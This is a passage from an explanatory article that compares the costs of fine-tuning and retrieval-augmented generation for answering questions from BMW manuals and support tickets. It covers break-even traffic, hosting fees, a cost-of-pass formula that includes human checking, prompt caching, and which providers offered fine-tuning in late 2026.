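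The break-even point depends heavily on the inputs. With GPT-4o mini, tokens cost about a seventeenth as much but hosting still costs $1.70 an hour, so fine-tuning needs about 8,300 requests an hour to break even. On the tickets, ten retrieved chunks come to 3,930 tokens, and GPT-4o breaks even at about 160 requests an hour. The study also omits the instruction template from the training cost. Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* recommends repeating the working instructions in every training example. With 300 extra tokens per pair, training costs $128 and the break-even point rises to about 720 requests an hour.

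Hosting makes up about 95% of the hourly cost. Microsoft warns that it charges by the hour for a deployed fine-tuned model whether or not anyone uses it, so a company whose staff use the model only during office hours also pays for it overnight. In *Hosting Costs?* (Truong-Jones, 2025), a customer asked on a Microsoft forum how to pause the $1.70 hourly charge, and the moderator explained that it applies for as long as the model is available.

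The costs are different for a company that runs an open model on rented hardware, because it pays for the machine under either method. Sturm and colleagues assumed a server with eight graphics processors at $23.72 an hour, so training on half the server for an hour costs $11.86. The price per token depends on how busy the server is. For the 70-billion-weight Llama, a million input tokens cost $0.38 at full load and $6.45 with six steady users. Fine-tuning becomes cheaper than retrieval after about 40,000 requests at full load, or 2,600 with six steady users.

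### The same calculation at current prices

OpenAI has replaced its models several times since mid-2025. In its November 2026 price list, *Flagship models*, GPT-6.2 Sol costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, and the stronger GPT-6.2 Astra costs $8 and $40. The fine-tuning list includes only GPT-4.1 and its smaller version, both due for retirement.

OpenAI lists a price for GPT-6 Luna, its recommended replacement for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, only under Flex, a service it is winding down. Flex prices are half the standard prices for the other models on both lists, so the table uses twice Luna's Flex price. The estimate is based on the manuals' token counts and on answers as short as GPT-4o's. Reasoning text would add output tokens.

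| Set-up | Token cost per request | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval with GPT-6.2 Astra | $0.0137 | none |
| Retrieval with GPT-6.2 Sol | $0.0034 | none |
| Retrieval with GPT-6 Luna | $0.0002 | none |
| Fine-tuned GPT-4.1 | $0.0013 | $11.85 |

OpenAI lists no hosting charge, so a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 would become cheaper than retrieval with Sol after about 5,500 requests, or 33 an hour with weekly retraining. Microsoft's hourly hosting charge raises the break-even point. If hosting still costs $1.70 an hour and the token prices for a fine-tuned GPT-4o haven't changed, that model breaks even with Sol at about 785 requests an hour.

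Retrieval with Luna costs about a seventh as much per request as the fine-tuned GPT-4.1, even before the cost of training, so fine-tuning never becomes the cheaper option. Prices for small models have fallen so far that ten extra chunks cost almost nothing. But OpenAI charges $2.50 per thousand calls to its hosted file search, so each search costs roughly 15 times as much as Luna's tokens. A company that runs its own search can avoid that fee.

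### Adding the cost of wrong answers

A cheap request isn't worth much if someone then has to find the right answer by hand. Sturm and colleagues extend a measure called Cost-of-Pass, which Erol and others proposed in 2025. The original measure divides the cost of one attempt by the success rate, so a system that is right half the time costs twice as much per right answer. The extended version adds people:

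total cost = (G + V + H(1 − R)(1 − S)) / (1 − R(1 − S))

- G is the cost of generating one answer, as calculated above.
- V is the cost of a person checking it. The study uses $0.10.
- H is the cost of a person doing the task without the system. The study uses $1.
- S is the success rate, the share of answers that are right.
- R is the retry rate, the chance that a user runs the system again after a wrong answer instead of giving up and doing the task by hand.

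Every attempt costs G + V. With probability 1 − S the answer is wrong, and the user either starts again (probability R) or pays H (probability 1 − R). The fraction is the average cost over all possible sequences of attempts.

The success rates in the next table are invented for illustration. The table assumes 1,000 requests an hour, a volume at which fine-tuning is cheaper per request than retrieval. It also assumes a retry rate of 0.8, except in the last column, where nobody retries.

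| GPT-4o on the manuals | Generation cost G | Assumed success rate | Total cost, R = 0.8 | Total cost, R = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | $0.0027 | 40% | $0.43 | $0.70 |
| Fine-tuned | $0.0029 | 50% | $0.34 | $0.60 |
| Retrieval | $0.0046 | 85% | $0.15 | $0.25 |
| Both | $0.0060 | 85% | $0.15 | $0.26 |

Of retrieval's 15 cents, about half a cent goes to tokens and the rest to checking and redoing work. With these numbers, an accuracy gain of less than one percentage point is enough to cover the cost of retrieval's longer prompt. Hosting costs can matter when traffic is very low. At 20 requests an hour, hosting a fine-tuned GPT-4o costs about $0.09 per request, almost as much as a person's check.

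The study's measured results followed the same pattern. Retrieval had the lowest total cost. Among unadapted models on the manuals, GPT-4o had a lower total cost than the 3-billion-weight Llama despite its higher token price, because it was right more often. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on the manuals did not significantly change its accuracy (p = 0.599). Adding fine-tuning to retrieval did not significantly change accuracy on the tickets either (p = 0.500), so a company that paid for both there would probably have wasted the training money.

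On the tickets, the unadapted system cost $1.43 per solved task, against $1 for a person working alone. The formula shows how bad a system must be for that to happen. Setting the total cost below H and simplifying gives

S > (G + V) / H

With the study's values, a system saves money only if more than about 10% of its answers are right, whatever the retry rate. Sturm and colleagues don't state the retry rate they used, but a total of $1.43 is possible only if the unadapted model got at most about 7% of the ticket questions right and users retried at least three quarters of the time. Few people would keep using a system that bad, so the $1.43 reflects persistent users more than a typical deployment.

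That low threshold depends on checking taking a tenth of the effort of doing the task. This probably doesn't hold for the driver with the tyre question, who can check "2.9 bar" only by opening the manual, which is the whole task. If checking takes half as much effort as the task, at least half of the answers must be right before the system saves anything. A retrieval system can make checking easier by showing the passage next to the answer, whereas a fine-tuned model has no passage to show. The study leaves out this advantage by using the same V for every version.

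The formula also assumes that a retry has the same chance of success as the first attempt. But a model that never learned a fact will usually fail again, and so will a search that returns the same wrong chunks. That makes the R = 0 column more realistic for knowledge questions. Finally, the formula leaves out the cost of wrong answers that the checker accepts, although soft tyres or a missed defect could cost far more than $1.

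### When the facts change

Sturm and colleagues found that the time between rebuilds affected costs less than the type of system, the model or the traffic. In their figures, hosting costs more than training, so retraining GPT-4o on the manuals every day instead of every week raises the break-even point only from about 520 to 660 requests an hour.

Their training cost is incomplete, though, because someone has to produce new question-answer pairs before each retraining and test the new model for lost abilities before it replaces the old one. The study doesn't include the cost of this labour. At GPT-4o's price, the output tokens for the manuals' 15,353 training and test pairs cost about $6. For a retrieval system, embedding one revised chunk costs about a thousandth of a cent.

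Providers also force retraining when they retire a model. As of August 2026, OpenAI planned to shut down fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 nano that October. It will retire GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, along with their fine-tuned versions, on 14 January 2027. When a provider retires the model in a retrieval system, the system's owner has to switch to another model and retest the prompt, which is much less work than retraining. Providers retire embedding models too. Microsoft scheduled the one in BMW's GPT systems for retirement in April 2027, but embedding all the manuals again costs about two cents.

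### Prompt caching and whole collections

Many requests begin with the same text, and prompt caching lets a provider store its processing of that text and reuse it. For GPT-6.2 Sol, OpenAI charges $0.10 per million cached input tokens instead of $2. Putting text into the cache costs $2.50 per million tokens if it stays for 30 minutes and $5 if it stays for 12 hours.

Caching saves little in ordinary retrieval, because the chunks change with every question. Only the 350-token template repeats, and caching it would cut the cost of a request with Sol by about a fifth, if the provider caches text that short. Caching saves much more when a developer skips the search and puts the entire collection in the prompt.

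BMW's manuals come to about 232,000 tokens. Sending them all to Sol costs $0.46 per request without caching. Caching lowers this to about $0.024, seven times the $0.0034 for retrieval, plus $1.16 every 12 hours to store the text. With the illustrative 85% success rate and a retry rate of 0.8, sending the whole collection would have to raise accuracy by about six points to justify the extra cost. It might if the search often misses the gold document.

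For a smaller collection, the search may not be worth building. For Sol, a cached prompt of about 28,000 tokens, or some 265 of BMW's chunks, costs no more per request than ten uncached chunks, not counting storage. The company pays for storage, like hosting, however few questions arrive. The tickets are too long for a GPT-4.1 prompt, since they total about 1.36 million tokens and the limit is one million. Providers may also charge more for very long prompts. Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Service pricing overview* lists a separate price for GPT-5.4 above 272,000 tokens.

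A prompt that contains the whole collection always includes the gold document, but it also includes every distractor, including the 2.4 bar sentence. Some recent models lost accuracy when researchers added long documents on the same subject, so a developer should test the full prompt before dropping the search. Context distillation avoids the long prompt by training its content into the weights, but it requires a training run and hosting for a custom model.

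### Who still sells fine-tuning

The break-even figures above matter only if a company can buy fine-tuning for a model it wants to use. In late 2026, fine-tuning is hard to buy for OpenAI's best models. The January 2027 cut-off for existing customers' training jobs comes only eight days before OpenAI retires GPT-4.1, so a company that fine-tunes GPT-4.1 in the last week will have little time to use it.

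Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its own cloud, has kept its fine-tuning service open for longer. In February 2026 it gave new customers until the end of March to start fine-tuning GPT-4o. Under its June schedule, existing customers can train GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 until at least April 2027 and run the resulting models until October 2027. For everyone else, training was due to end in October 2026. That month, Microsoft offered fine-tuning for GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, the GPT-4.1 family, o4-mini and the open model gpt-oss-20b, but not for any GPT-5 or GPT-6 model. In May it had offered GPT-5 fine-tuning in a private preview, by reinforcement learning only.

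Google, by contrast, is extending fine-tuning to newer models, though after a gap. One customer wrote in *When will supervised fine-tuning be available for Gemini 3.x models* on Google's developer forum that their service ran on a fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was due to shut down in June 2026, and that they had no newer model to fine-tune. In mid-2026, Google Cloud announced a preview of supervised fine-tuning for two smaller models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 3.5 Flash, in its *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*. By late November, it had made fine-tuning generally available for Gemini 3.8 Flash, a recent model but not one of the Gemini 4 models.

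Fine-tuning can still save money when it teaches a small model a task that would otherwise need a larger one or a long prompt. Microsoft reported in December 2025 that Docusign had cut its cost per document by more than half with fine-tuned models. This is a vendor's account of its own customer, and it concerns document processing rather than the recall of new facts.

The remaining choice is an open model. A company can fine-tune it whenever it likes, and no provider can retire the copy on the company's own server. But the company has to keep that server busy, because by BMW's figures, input tokens for the 70-billion-parameter Llama cost 17 times as much under light load.
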